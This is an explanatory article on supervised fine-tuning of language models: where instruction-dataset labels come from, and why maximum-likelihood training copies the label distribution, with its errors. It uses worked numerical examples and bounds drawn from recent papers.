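# Supervised fine-tuning as imitation: when an instruction dataset's labels stand in for preferred behaviour

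## Instruction datasets and how models are trained on them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage of training at which a language model learns to answer requests rather than merely continue text. Developers take a model already trained on a large part of the web, assemble an instruction dataset, and adjust the model until it gives high probability to the responses in that dataset. Each entry pairs a prompt with one or more responses, which are called labels. The prompt is whatever text the model receives, from a single question to a whole conversation so far. A label can be an essay or a working program, whereas in older machine learning it was a tag such as "spam". Because SFT trains the model to imitate the labels, the model's behaviour depends a good deal on who wrote them and what they were trying to do.

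### Next tokens, responses and policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of "The study found that". A model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. To produce text, software draws one token from this distribution (a step called sampling), adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end.

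A setting called temperature changes the odds before each draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a lower one favours choices that were already likely. In Barolo's example, "participants" is about 2.7 times as likely as "students". The ratio rises to 7.1 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 1.6 at a temperature of 2.

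Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁ to y_T,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where y_{<t} stands for the tokens of the response before position t. A model seen this way, as a rule that assigns a probability to each response for each prompt, is a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

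Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The training software shows the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, and changes the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to annotate the text, because it already contains the tokens the model is trained to predict. The result is a base model, which continues an instruction as it would any other text. Given an exam question, it may well write a second question instead of an answer.

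### What one entry looks like, and which tokens count

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and other Swiss institutions, and illustrates their conversation format with an example. A system prompt gives the model's name and abilities. A developer's message turns on step-by-step reasoning and declares a weather tool, and the user asks about the weather in Bern. In its response, the model first notes that the question calls for the tool, then calls it with "Bern" as the city. The tool returns 18 degrees and partly cloudy, which the model reports to the user in one sentence. Special markers show where each part begins and ends.

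SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. Every token costs minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a token with probability 0.5 costs 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 costs 4.6. What differs is the set of tokens that count. If s is the full sequence, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi(s_t \mid s_{<t}),$$

where m_t is 1 for tokens the model should learn to produce and 0 for the rest. In the Bern example the reasoning, the tool call and the final sentence count. The system prompt, the tool declaration and the question do not, and neither does the weather reading, which sits in the middle of the response but came from outside the model. These tokens still matter, because the model conditions on them; it just gets no credit for predicting them. Xu and colleagues introduced new markers around tool outputs for this purpose. The brackets they had used before merge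 with neighbouring characters into hundreds of different tokens, and no filter could pick them out reliably.

Developers commonly leave the prompt out of the loss, as *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's model for businesses, describes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a loss on prompt tokens uses training signal on predicting users' questions and can lead the model to memorise them. Some developers also leave out the earlier responses in a conversation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a large open model from NVIDIA, describes chat data in which only the last response counts towards the loss. NVIDIA deliberately put weaker answers into some of the earlier turns so that the model would see flawed histories without being trained to produce them. The same conversations can therefore supply different labels, depending on which tokens are masked out of the loss.

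### Where SFT comes in the order of training

Training usually runs from pretraining to SFT to some form of reward-based training, in which the model produces its own responses, these are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, using scores from a reward model. This second network was trained on comparisons, which are annotators' judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer instead. Recent pipelines keep the order and add steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI pretrained its open model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then applied SFT, then direct preference optimisation (which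 learns from comparisons without a separate reward model), then reinforcement learning. NVIDIA follows SFT and reinforcement learning with a stage in which more than ten specialised models serve as teachers.

### Whose choices the labels record

InstructGPT is the classic example of a model trained on labels written by hired contractors. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a test to screen them for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful output. Researchers trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's test page, with at most 200 from any one user. The contractors had to write the very first prompts themselves, because people seldom sent plain instructions to the models of the time. The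 resulting dataset had about 13,000 training prompts with written answers, known as demonstrations, and another 33,000 prompts for which the contractors ranked the models' responses. Over 96% of the data was in English.

OpenAI asked the contractors to infer what the user who had sent each prompt wanted, and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. Each demonstration therefore records a contractor's guess, made under OpenAI's guidelines, about what someone else wanted. Ouyang and colleagues describe the outcome as alignment with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and don't claim to have captured human values more broadly.

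A cheaper method reuses old benchmarks. FLAN, which Google researchers published in 2021, takes existing language-processing tasks and puts an instruction in front of each item. A collection of film reviews tagged positive or negative becomes a set of requests to say whether a review is favourable, with a one-word label. The people who built the benchmarks chose the tasks and labels, and they picked tasks that a program could grade. Those tasks are a poor match for what people ask models to do. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model can therefore learn very little about how to write a letter from a FLAN label, even a correct one.

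In 2023 a group at Stanford University showed how cheaply labels could be produced by releasing Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. An OpenAI model had written both the instructions and the answers, starting from a small set of human examples. Some of the answers were wrong, but the method spread. Model-written labels reflect choices made by the people who trained the model that wrote them, and a model trained on those labels can pick up these choices without its developers intending it. Developers have removed the traces they thought to look for, but others may remain. Xu and colleagues found answers in a multilingual dataset that named EuroLLM, a different model, as the speaker, so they had three other models write new answers with the Apertus identity in the system prompt. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed examples that mention other developers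 and reasoning that reflects Chinese political values.

Developers rarely use a model's first answer as the label. For its chat data, NVIDIA drew several candidates per prompt from the model GLM-5 and kept the one a reward model scored highest, so the label also depends on how the reward model scores answers. For one set of coding problems, Ettinger and colleagues drew up to 16 solutions per prompt from another model and kept those that passed tests, though GPT-4.1 had written the tests.

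A company can filter its own model's output in the same way. Barolo cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which used 800,000 samples generated by its flagship model to fine-tune smaller ones. The filter largely determines which responses become training examples. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, the filter keeps responses that give that answer, but when someone asks for advice on a difficult conversation with a parent, it keeps whatever the judge happens to favour, and the judge is often another model.

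The last method starts from a written specification of how a model should behave. The Apertus project publishes a charter of principles, and its SFT data includes 88 question-and-answer pairs about it. NVIDIA applies the idea to safety on a larger scale. It assigns a response policy to each risky prompt and has a model write an answer that follows the policy, which yields about 45,000 examples in English and 15,000 in each of six other languages. This method at least puts the choices about preferred behaviour in writing, but the examples reflect a model's interpretation of those choices.

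### A recipe from October 2026

*Apertus 1.5* documents its data in unusual detail. The text part of its final SFT mixture contains 3,707,851 samples, about 285 times the number of InstructGPT's demonstration prompts.

| Category | Samples | Share | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual chat | 957,682 | 25.8% | SmolTalk2 Multilingual (653,834) |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 950,645 | 25.6% | OpenMathReasoning (666,344) |
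| Code and tool use | 733,714 | 19.8% | OpenCodeReasoning v2 (512,428) |
| Regional | 568,978 | 15.3% | WikiQA (482,799) |
| Medicine | 269,294 | 7.3% | MedMCQA (156,355) |
| General instructions and safety | 227,538 | 6.1% | Augmented instruction-following data (184,580) |

OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote, is the closest dataset in this list to InstructGPT's demonstrations. It supplies 7,028 samples, or 0.2%. The charter pairs make up a negligible share. Models wrote much of the rest, and Xu and colleagues name Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and MiniMax-M2.7 as sources of worked reasoning for mathematics and instruction following.

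The team also chose labels to suit the model that would be trained on them. It first trained an auxiliary version of the smaller Apertus model, without reasoning, and had it attempt selected questions with checkable answers eight times each. If at least one attempt succeeded, the question kept a plain answer. If all eight failed, the team gave it a verified chain of reasoning. Only 11.9% of 400,000 prompts from OpenMathReasoning kept the plain answer, compared with 99% of the instruction-following prompts. The team did this because, in trials, training on reasoning raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points when the model reasoned before answering, but lowered instruction-following scores by 12 to 14 points.

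Other labels are meant to teach restraint. A model that sees tools only in conversations that use them never learns when not to use them, so the team added tool declarations to 131,557 conversations in which the right response is to answer without using a tool. The team also replaced the answers in a public safety dataset after finding that the original answers refused harmless requests and sometimes complied with dangerous ones.

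The older datasets are now used mainly as parts of larger ones. The 2,152,112 SFT prompts for the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3 include 89,981 from FLAN, about 4%, and 7,132 from OpenAssistant. Ettinger and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced answers written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, so the standard for a good answer changed as newer models became available.

People still help build instruction datasets, but their role has changed. For its hardest search tasks, NVIDIA worked with data vendors to find questions that take 50 to 100 searches to answer, then had two Chinese models, MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 5.1, answer them.

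### Human labels that a chatbot wrote

A label may have come from a model even when a person was paid to supply it. The best recent measurement concerns Prolific, a platform that recruits people for paid online studies. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users against the same people's submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%. Yet 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once, and 21 of them accounted for nearly two thirds of the cases. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the study's instructions visibly forbade AI and a payment decision was on record.

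Other figures look more alarming. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers and found that 44 of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers had noticed model-written ones. They also cite earlier estimates that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text. Much of the difference between the figures comes from what they count. The survey counts any researcher who has seen even one such answer in five years, while the 68% includes workers who have submitted only one.

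The relevant figure for an instruction dataset is the share of affected submissions, and 1% is probably too low an estimate. Prolific's studies include many rating scales and multiple-choice questions, whereas a demonstration is a piece of writing. Sehgal and colleagues also found that assistance was more likely in longer and better-paid tasks. Their data covered only ChatGPT, but three quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. Neither study covers the firms that sell training data to AI developers.

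### The assumption behind the labels

Developers who fine-tune a model on an instruction dataset treat its labels as examples of what people want. The loss function handles every label the same way, as text to make more probable, whether it is a contractor's careful answer, a one-word benchmark key or a paragraph from a rival's chatbot. Any judgement about whether a label is worth imitating has to be made before training, by whoever builds the dataset.

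Even a carefully made dataset can record behaviour other than what its makers want. When Ouyang and colleagues collected their training data, they prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, they told the labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers really cared about those qualities. A model that copied the demonstrations perfectly would therefore have put helpfulness first.

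## What maximum likelihood makes the model copy

A model that perfectly imitated a set of demonstrations would give each response as often as the process behind the dataset supplies it as the label, rather than reproduce any one annotator's answers. For a prompt x, these frequencies make up the label distribution, P_data(y|x). Maximum likelihood chooses the model that makes the observed labels most probable. Minimising the SFT loss does the same, because the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

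Two invented questions illustrate the consequences. Question 1 asks for the capital of Australia. Of the annotators, 60% write "Canberra", 30% give the same answer inside a paragraph nobody asked for, and 10% write "Sydney". Question 2 asks why summer is warmer than winter. 30% of the annotators attribute it to the tilt of the Earth's axis, while 70% repeat the common misconception that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. Each response also has a true value, R*(x, y), which is how good it is for the people concerned. Nobody observes true value directly, so the example assigns each response a made-up value from 0 to 1.

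| Question | Response | Share of labels | True value | Share × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short and correct | 60% | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Correct but padded | 30% | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 1 | Wrong | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Correct | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Common misconception | 70% | 0 | 0 |

A model that copied these shares exactly would score 0.84 on Question 1 and 0.30 on Question 2.

### Why the best fit is the label distribution

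Take a single prompt and suppose that its label is a random draw from P_data. The expected loss of a policy π is then

$$L(\pi) = \sum_y P_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\,[-\log \pi(y \mid x)].$$

Inside the brackets, add and subtract log P_data(y|x). The sum separates into two parts:

$$L(\pi) = \underbrace{-\sum_y P_{\text{data}} \log P_{\text{data}}}_{\text{entropy of the labels}} + \underbrace{\sum_y P_{\text{data}} \log \frac{P_{\text{data}}}{\pi}}_{\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi)}.$$

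The entropy measures how unpredictable the labels are. It depends only on the annotators, so training cannot change it. The second part, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy is from the label distribution. It is never negative. Because the logarithm is a concave function, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and so

$$-\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y P_{\text{data}} \log \frac{\pi}{P_{\text{data}}} \le \log \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \le \log 1 = 0.$$

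The divergence reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, the best model is therefore P_data(y|x).

Huang, Yan and colleagues give the same result averaged over all prompts in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026). They also show that it holds for the token-by-token loss used in training, which sums exactly to the loss on the whole response.

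For Question 1, the entropy is 0.90 (using natural logarithms), which is the lowest average loss any model can reach. A model that answers "Canberra" 98% of the time and gives each of the other responses 1% of the time has a true value of 0.99, well above the 0.84 of a perfect copy, but its loss is 1.85. Training it on enough of these labels would bring the loss down to 0.90 and the value down to 0.84.

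The algebra is the same whoever wrote the labels. If a teacher model wrote them, its policy replaces P_data, which gives what Huang and colleagues describe as classical knowledge distillation. If the developer filters candidate answers first, as NVIDIA did with a reward model, P_data is the distribution of the answers that pass the filter. If a filter removed every wrong answer to Question 1, two thirds of the remaining answers would be short and one third padded, and a model that copied this distribution perfectly would score 0.93.

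### Why the model covers bad labels too

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. SFT minimises the forward version, KL(P_data || π), which averages over the labels. If annotators sometimes give a response and the model never does, the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite, and so is the loss. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, call the outcome mode-covering, meaning that the model can produce every response in the demonstrations. The reverse version, KL(π || P_data), averages over the model's own responses. It penalises the model for producing responses that annotators rarely write, but only slightly for leaving out responses they do write.

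Suppose a model never answers "Sydney" and otherwise keeps to the annotators' proportions. Its forward divergence from the labels is infinite, but its reverse divergence is only 0.11, and it is the better model, with a value of 0.93. Zeng and colleagues suggest that minimizing the reverse divergence can suit a developer who wants to imitate some aspects of the demonstrations and discard others. This is harder to do, because the model has to generate responses during training and the developer needs an estimate of how likely the annotators would have been to write them, which the labels alone don't provide.

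Reversing the divergence wouldn't solve the problem, because the reverse divergence favours dropping rare responses, and rare responses need not be bad. If a model had to settle on a single answer to Question 2, the reverse divergence would be 0.36 for the misconception and 1.20 for the correct explanation, so training would favour the misconception. *DRIFT* (2026), on a method for training models over several turns of conversation, proves that both versions have the same minimum when the model can represent the target exactly, though the minima may differ for a model of limited capacity. With unlimited capacity, a model trained on the reverse divergence would also answer "Sydney" one time in ten, because the bad labels are part of the target in either direction. The forward divergence also heavily penalises any model that leaves them out.

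The loss also doesn't depend on how much an error matters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on training OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, points out that the likelihood objective treats an important error, such as making up a fact, the same as an unimportant one, such as picking a different synonym. The objective also rewards the model for putting probability on every human demonstration, including the poor ones. This is because the formula contains the probabilities of responses but not R*. Halving the probability of a token in the label adds 0.69 to the loss, whether the lost probability goes from "film" to "movie" or from 1912 to 1921.

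*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the corresponding assumption for single tokens, which is that the token in the label is the best continuation, although other tokens may be equally good or the label may be noisy. Some developers respond by weighting tokens differently.

### The assumption, stated formally

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, set the goal of fine-tuning beside what SFT actually optimises. The goal is preferred behaviour, π*, the policy whose responses have the highest true value on the prompts that people will send:

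$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{use}}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R^*(x, y)].$$

SFT instead solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim P_{\text{data}}}\,[-\log \pi(y \mid x)].$$

Using the second to pursue the first, they write, implicitly assumes that the conditional label distribution is "a faithful proxy" for π*.

In the first objective, the prompts come from users after release (P_use) and the model supplies the responses. The second objective lacks R* and also takes both prompts and responses from the dataset. A model can therefore match its labels on every kind of prompt in the dataset and still face questions that no annotator answered.

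The objectives also have different optimal distributions. Expected value is an average over the model's responses, so it is highest when all the probability is on the best response, or shared in any way among responses that tie for best. On Question 1, π* always answers "Canberra". Maximum likelihood instead reproduces the whole spread of labels, so the two objectives agree only where every label is among the best responses to its prompt.

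Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to defects in the dataset, shifts that arise in training, reward models that are poor proxies for true value, and the limits of imitation itself. They wrote their position paper to argue for weighting tokens unequally, but the formal statement and part of their case against relying on scale hold without that proposal. More labels from the same annotators would give a more precise estimate of P_data but would not change P_data itself.

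Much of the literature builds the assumption into its notation. Zeng and colleagues write the label distribution as π^E, the "expert policy", and treat each response as a golden answer. They relate SFT to behavioural cloning, in which an agent is trained by supervised learning to take the action an expert took in the same situation. The name "expert" fits if the annotators are experts, but 70% of the labels for Question 2 are wrong.

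### The label gap and the copying error

Write V(π) for the average true value of a policy's responses over some fixed set of prompts. Adding and subtracting V(P_data), the value of a perfect copy, divides the trained model's shortfall in two:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi) = \underbrace{[V(\pi^*) - V(P_{\text{data}})]}_{\text{label gap}} + \underbrace{[V(P_{\text{data}}) - V(\pi)]}_{\text{copying error}}.$$

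The label gap is the value lost because the labels are worse than preferred behaviour, and it is 0.16 on Question 1 and 0.70 on Question 2. The copying error is the value lost because the model does not match the labels. Suppose a trained model answers Question 1 correctly and briefly 50% of the time, correctly but with padding 30% of the time, and wrongly 20% of the time. It scores 0.74, so its copying error is 0.10 and its total shortfall is 0.26. A larger model or more labels from the same annotators could remove the copying error, but removing the label gap would require different labels or a different training target.

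The label gap can't be negative, because no policy beats π*, but the copying error can be. The model that answers "Canberra" 98% of the time has a copying error of about −0.15, because the way it departs from the labels happens to be an improvement. Sampling at a low temperature has a similar effect on Question 1 and the opposite effect on Question 2.

When true value lies between 0 and 1, a close copy guarantees a small copying error. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that the error is at most the total variation distance between the model and the label distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of responses. For the model in the last example it is 0.10, exactly the copying error, because all the misplaced probability moved from the best answer to a worthless one. Pinsker's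 inequality, a standard result, links the distance to the loss by showing that the distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Here the divergence is 0.04, which allows an error of up to 0.14.

Joshi and colleagues also show how the error shrinks as the dataset grows, provided the label-writer belongs to a limited, known class of policies. In general, the error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. If every label is optimal, it is inversely proportional to the number of examples. These guarantees compare the model with whoever wrote the labels and don't account for the label gap. A model can match the answers to Question 2 perfectly, satisfy every bound and still score 0.30. The guarantees also assume that training finds the best fit, which Zeng and colleagues point out can't be ensured for neural networks.

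*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, states that imitation can bring a model up to the level of whoever wrote the demonstrations, but no higher. When a dataset has many annotators, an exact copy matches only the average of the pool, so it scores 0.84 where an annotator who always writes "Canberra" scores 1. But this ceiling applies only to exact copying, and a model with a negative copying error is above it.

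Ratings from the Reddit experiment give a rough idea of the two parts. Stiennon and colleagues had people score summaries from 1 to 7. The labels, which were summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, got the top score 23% of the time. Summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on those labels got it 20% of the time. Most of the shortfall from the top score was therefore already in the labels. The comparison is rough because the raters gave few top scores and the researchers sampled from the model at temperature 0, which removes much of the spread it had learned.

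### The same distribution or the same value

A faithful proxy could mean a label distribution identical to π*, or one that is merely as valuable. The second is much easier to achieve. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its correct solutions differ in approach, detail, wording and even spacing, and there are far too many to list. Any of them earns full marks, so a model loses nothing by solving the problem differently from the person who wrote the label. They therefore require only that the model's value come close to the label-writer's, without requiring their distributions to match.

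Matching the distribution can even make a model's answers worse. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, consider a coin that lands heads more often than tails. If the share of heads is 70%, a model trained on a record of past tosses learns to write "heads" 70% of the time. When a user asks it to predict the next toss, it will be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, whereas a model that always writes "heads" will be right with probability 0.70. If the user instead asks how likely heads is, the best response is to say 70% every time.

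What the model learns therefore depends on what the annotators were doing when they wrote the labels. Wagner and Abend note that if the data consists of predictions, ordinary language-model training will produce the single best guess. Sensible annotators asked to predict the toss would all write "heads", and a perfect copy of them would do the same. Annotators asked to report a toss they had just seen would produce the 70/30 split. The loss function is the same in both cases, and a "heads" label reads the same whether it is a prediction or a report.

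Some uses do need the distribution itself, such as simulating survey respondents, where a model that always gave the most popular answer would be useless. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether SFT can make a model reproduce that distribution. They fine-tuned four small models on answers from two large American surveys and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. They then compared the probability that two of the model's answers match with the proportion of matching pairs among real respondents.

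On Question 1 that probability is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A model that always gave the same answer would have a probability of 1, or 2.2 times the human level. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were much too uniform. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. With fewer examples, the one model that had started near the human level rose to 2.2 times that level on one survey before it recovered. The researchers also trained the models on people's solutions to programming problems. Two models had started out more varied than the human programmers and two less varied, and fine-tuning moved both pairs closer to the human level.

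This is good evidence that SFT reproduces the spread of a population's answers, as the derivation predicts. It is weaker evidence about whether the common answers are the right ones. A model that answered Question 1 wrongly 60% of the time, with padding 30% of the time, and briefly and correctly 10% of the time would also have a matching probability of 0.46, and its value would be 0.34.

Joshi and colleagues doubt that language models need to match a distribution of answers, even where people disagree. They argue that a model should then give a fuller answer that reflects its uncertainty, rather than imitate the mix of answers in a particular population. That seems right for one person asking one factual question, but it is less convincing for creative work. If a thousand people ask for a name for their bakery, each could receive an excellent suggestion and still be worse off because the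 other 999 received it too. Scoring true value one response at a time leaves out this harm, which variety in the labels can help prevent.

### One label per prompt

In the example so far, many annotators answer each question, but most instruction datasets have only one label per prompt. A developer who looks up Question 1 finds one answer and can't tell whether 60% or 10% of annotators would have given it.

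*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes the empirical distribution, which gives equal weight to each pair in the dataset and none to anything else, from the unknown distribution that produced those pairs. The derivation can apply to either. SFT minimises its loss on the empirical distribution. If every prompt appears once, with one label, the entropy of the label given the prompt is zero, and a model of unlimited capacity fits this distribution best by memorising every label. The result that the best model is P_data(y|x) concerns the unknown distribution, which isn't available during training.

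A model gets from one to the other by treating similar prompts alike. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 questions about capital cities, with 600 short correct labels, 300 padded ones and 100 wrong ones. Suppose too that nothing in a question indicates which kind of label it has. The model then has to use the same three probabilities, a, b and c, throughout, and its total loss is

$$-600 \log a - 300 \log b - 100 \log c.$$

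The earlier derivation puts the minimum at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model has recovered the annotators' habits from data with only one answer per question.

The answers a model learns to give depend on which prompts it can tell apart. Annotators are more likely to get a capital wrong when a more famous city comes to mind, as with Australia or Turkey. A model too crude to pick up this pattern would make errors at a low rate for every country. A better model would learn that the wrong answers belong to countries like these, so it would almost always give the right capital of France but fairly often give the wrong capital of Australia. It would match the true P_data(y|x) more closely for each question and reproduce the misconception more accurately.

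In some cases, no number of examples is enough for a model to learn to copy the label-writer's distribution over answers. Joshi and colleagues describe a setting with infinitely many questions in which every answer is correct, so any model matches the label-writer's value without training. But if the label-writer chooses among the answers differently for each question, with no pattern connecting the choices, the labels for old questions carry no information about new ones.

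They also construct a case in which maximum likelihood fails on value. The possible answers are 0 and 1, and only 0 is ever right. The learner can choose any policy that always answers correctly under at least one of two hypotheses, that only 0 is right or that both answers are. Every label in the dataset is 0, so the best fit answers 0 on the dataset's prompts. A policy that also answers 1 on new prompts fits the labels just as well. If most test prompts are new, such a policy can have a value close to zero even though every label was correct.

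Real language models don't usually fail this badly, because a network that has learned to answer 0 on thousands of prompts tends to answer 0 on the next one. That tendency comes from the network and its pretraining, not from the loss, which only scores the labels in the dataset.

Having one label per prompt also makes the copying error hard to measure. Developers can compute the loss on labels they kept out of training, but that loss is the sum of the entropy and the divergence, and they don't know the entropy. An average loss of 1.0 would mean a nearly perfect copy on questions like Question 1, where the minimum is 0.90, but a poor one on questions that every annotator answers identically, where the minimum is 0. Skobelev and colleagues could check their models against people because they used only combinations of question and group with at least 60 respondents. Developers with an ordinary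 instruction dataset would have to collect more answers to the same prompts.

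## How closely the trained model follows its labels

The copying error is hard to measure, but researchers know that it grows in long responses, where an early mistake can affect everything after it. It also grows when a prompt is unlike any in the dataset, because the model has no similar example to copy.

### Slips that carry forward

During SFT, the model predicts each token of a label from the label's earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the model is used after training, there is no label, so it predicts each token from the ones it has already sampled.

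Suppose a label works out 17 × 24 in steps: 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the total is 408. In training, the model may give some probability to 64 as the second product. This increases the loss, but the model's next input is still 68, so it is only trained to add 340 and 68. In use, it may sample 64, add correctly, and get 404. To recover, it would have to detect the error and go back, which no label in this dataset demonstrates. Shen and colleagues argue that SFT in general presents every earlier step as correct, so the model never learns to recover from a wrong one.

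Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how costly this can be. They studied programs that learn by imitation to play video games, including a kart-racing game. A kart that drifts off the demonstrator's line reaches parts of the track that the demonstrations never covered, where it is more likely to go wrong again. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is still on the demonstrated path, and in the worst case gets every later step wrong too. The first mistake comes at step t with probability at most ε and ruins T − t + 1 of the T steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

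$$\varepsilon\,[T + (T-1) + \dots + 1] = \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the length. If ε is 0.001, a response of 100 tokens contains about 5 wrong ones on average and a response of 200 tokens about 19. A model that recovered at once from every slip would average 0.1 and 0.2.

### A bound that doesn't depend on length

Shen and colleagues treat faster-than-linear growth as a general feature of SFT, which is too strong. The calculation above keeps ε fixed as responses get longer, and it says nothing about which loss produced the model. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra analysed the log loss, the one SFT uses. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate their result for text generation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

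$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, P_{\text{data}}) \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here π̂ is the trained model, n is the number of labelled prompts, and |Π| is the number of policies that training could have selected. D_H² is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the sum of (√π̂(y|x) − √P_data(y|x))² over all whole responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no response in common. If the true value lies between 0 and 1, the copying error is at most D_H.

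Response length does not appear in the bound because the proof compares policies on whole responses. It can do this because training on tokens selects the policy that makes the whole labels most probable. For a rival policy π at squared distance D² from the label-writer's policy, the expected value of √(π/P_data) on one label is 1 − D²/2, which is at most e^(−D²/2). For n independent labels, the expected value of the product is at most e^(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that π fits the labels at least as well as the label-writer's policy is also at most e^(−nD²/2). Summing over all |Π| policies gives a failure probability of at most |Π|e^(−nD²/2), and setting that equal to δ gives the bound.

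Suppose fine-tuning adjusts 1,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits. Then |Π| is 2^16,000, and its natural logarithm is about 11,090. With a million labels and δ = 0.01, the squared distance is at most 0.022 and the copying error at most 0.15, regardless of response length. The earlier model that answered Question 1 wrongly 20% of the time also had a squared distance of 0.022 from its annotators, and its copying error was 0.10.

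The result depends on three conditions. The set Π must contain the label-writer's policy, because the proof compares every other policy with it. The model must use the same parameters at every position, as language models do; giving each of 500 positions its own 1,000 parameters would make log |Π| 500 times as large. The total value of a response must also have a fixed upper limit. If each correct token earned a point, spoiling a longer response would lose more points.

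The bound shows that the error per token need not stay fixed as labels get longer, because longer labels also give the model more tokens to learn from. Its numerical values are less useful, since the same formula would need more than 150 billion labels to guarantee anything for a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters.

The limit on copying error is tighter if the label-writer is consistent. If the writer always gives the same response to a prompt, and the model gives that response with probability q, the model loses at most 1 − q in value. The squared distance is 2 − 2√q, which is never smaller than 1 − q, so the loss is never more than the squared distance. In the example, this lowers the limit from 0.15 to 0.022. Human annotators vary, so the limit of 0.15 applies to them, and guaranteeing 0.022 would take about 45 times as many labels. Like the guarantees that Joshi and colleagues proved,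 this one holds whether or not the writer's responses are good.

### When the model can't match the writer

Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student that may be unable to represent the teacher's policy. This matters in practice because larger models write many of today's labels. When the student can't represent the teacher's policy, minimizing the log loss can select a model much worse than the best one available, and the disadvantage can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence.

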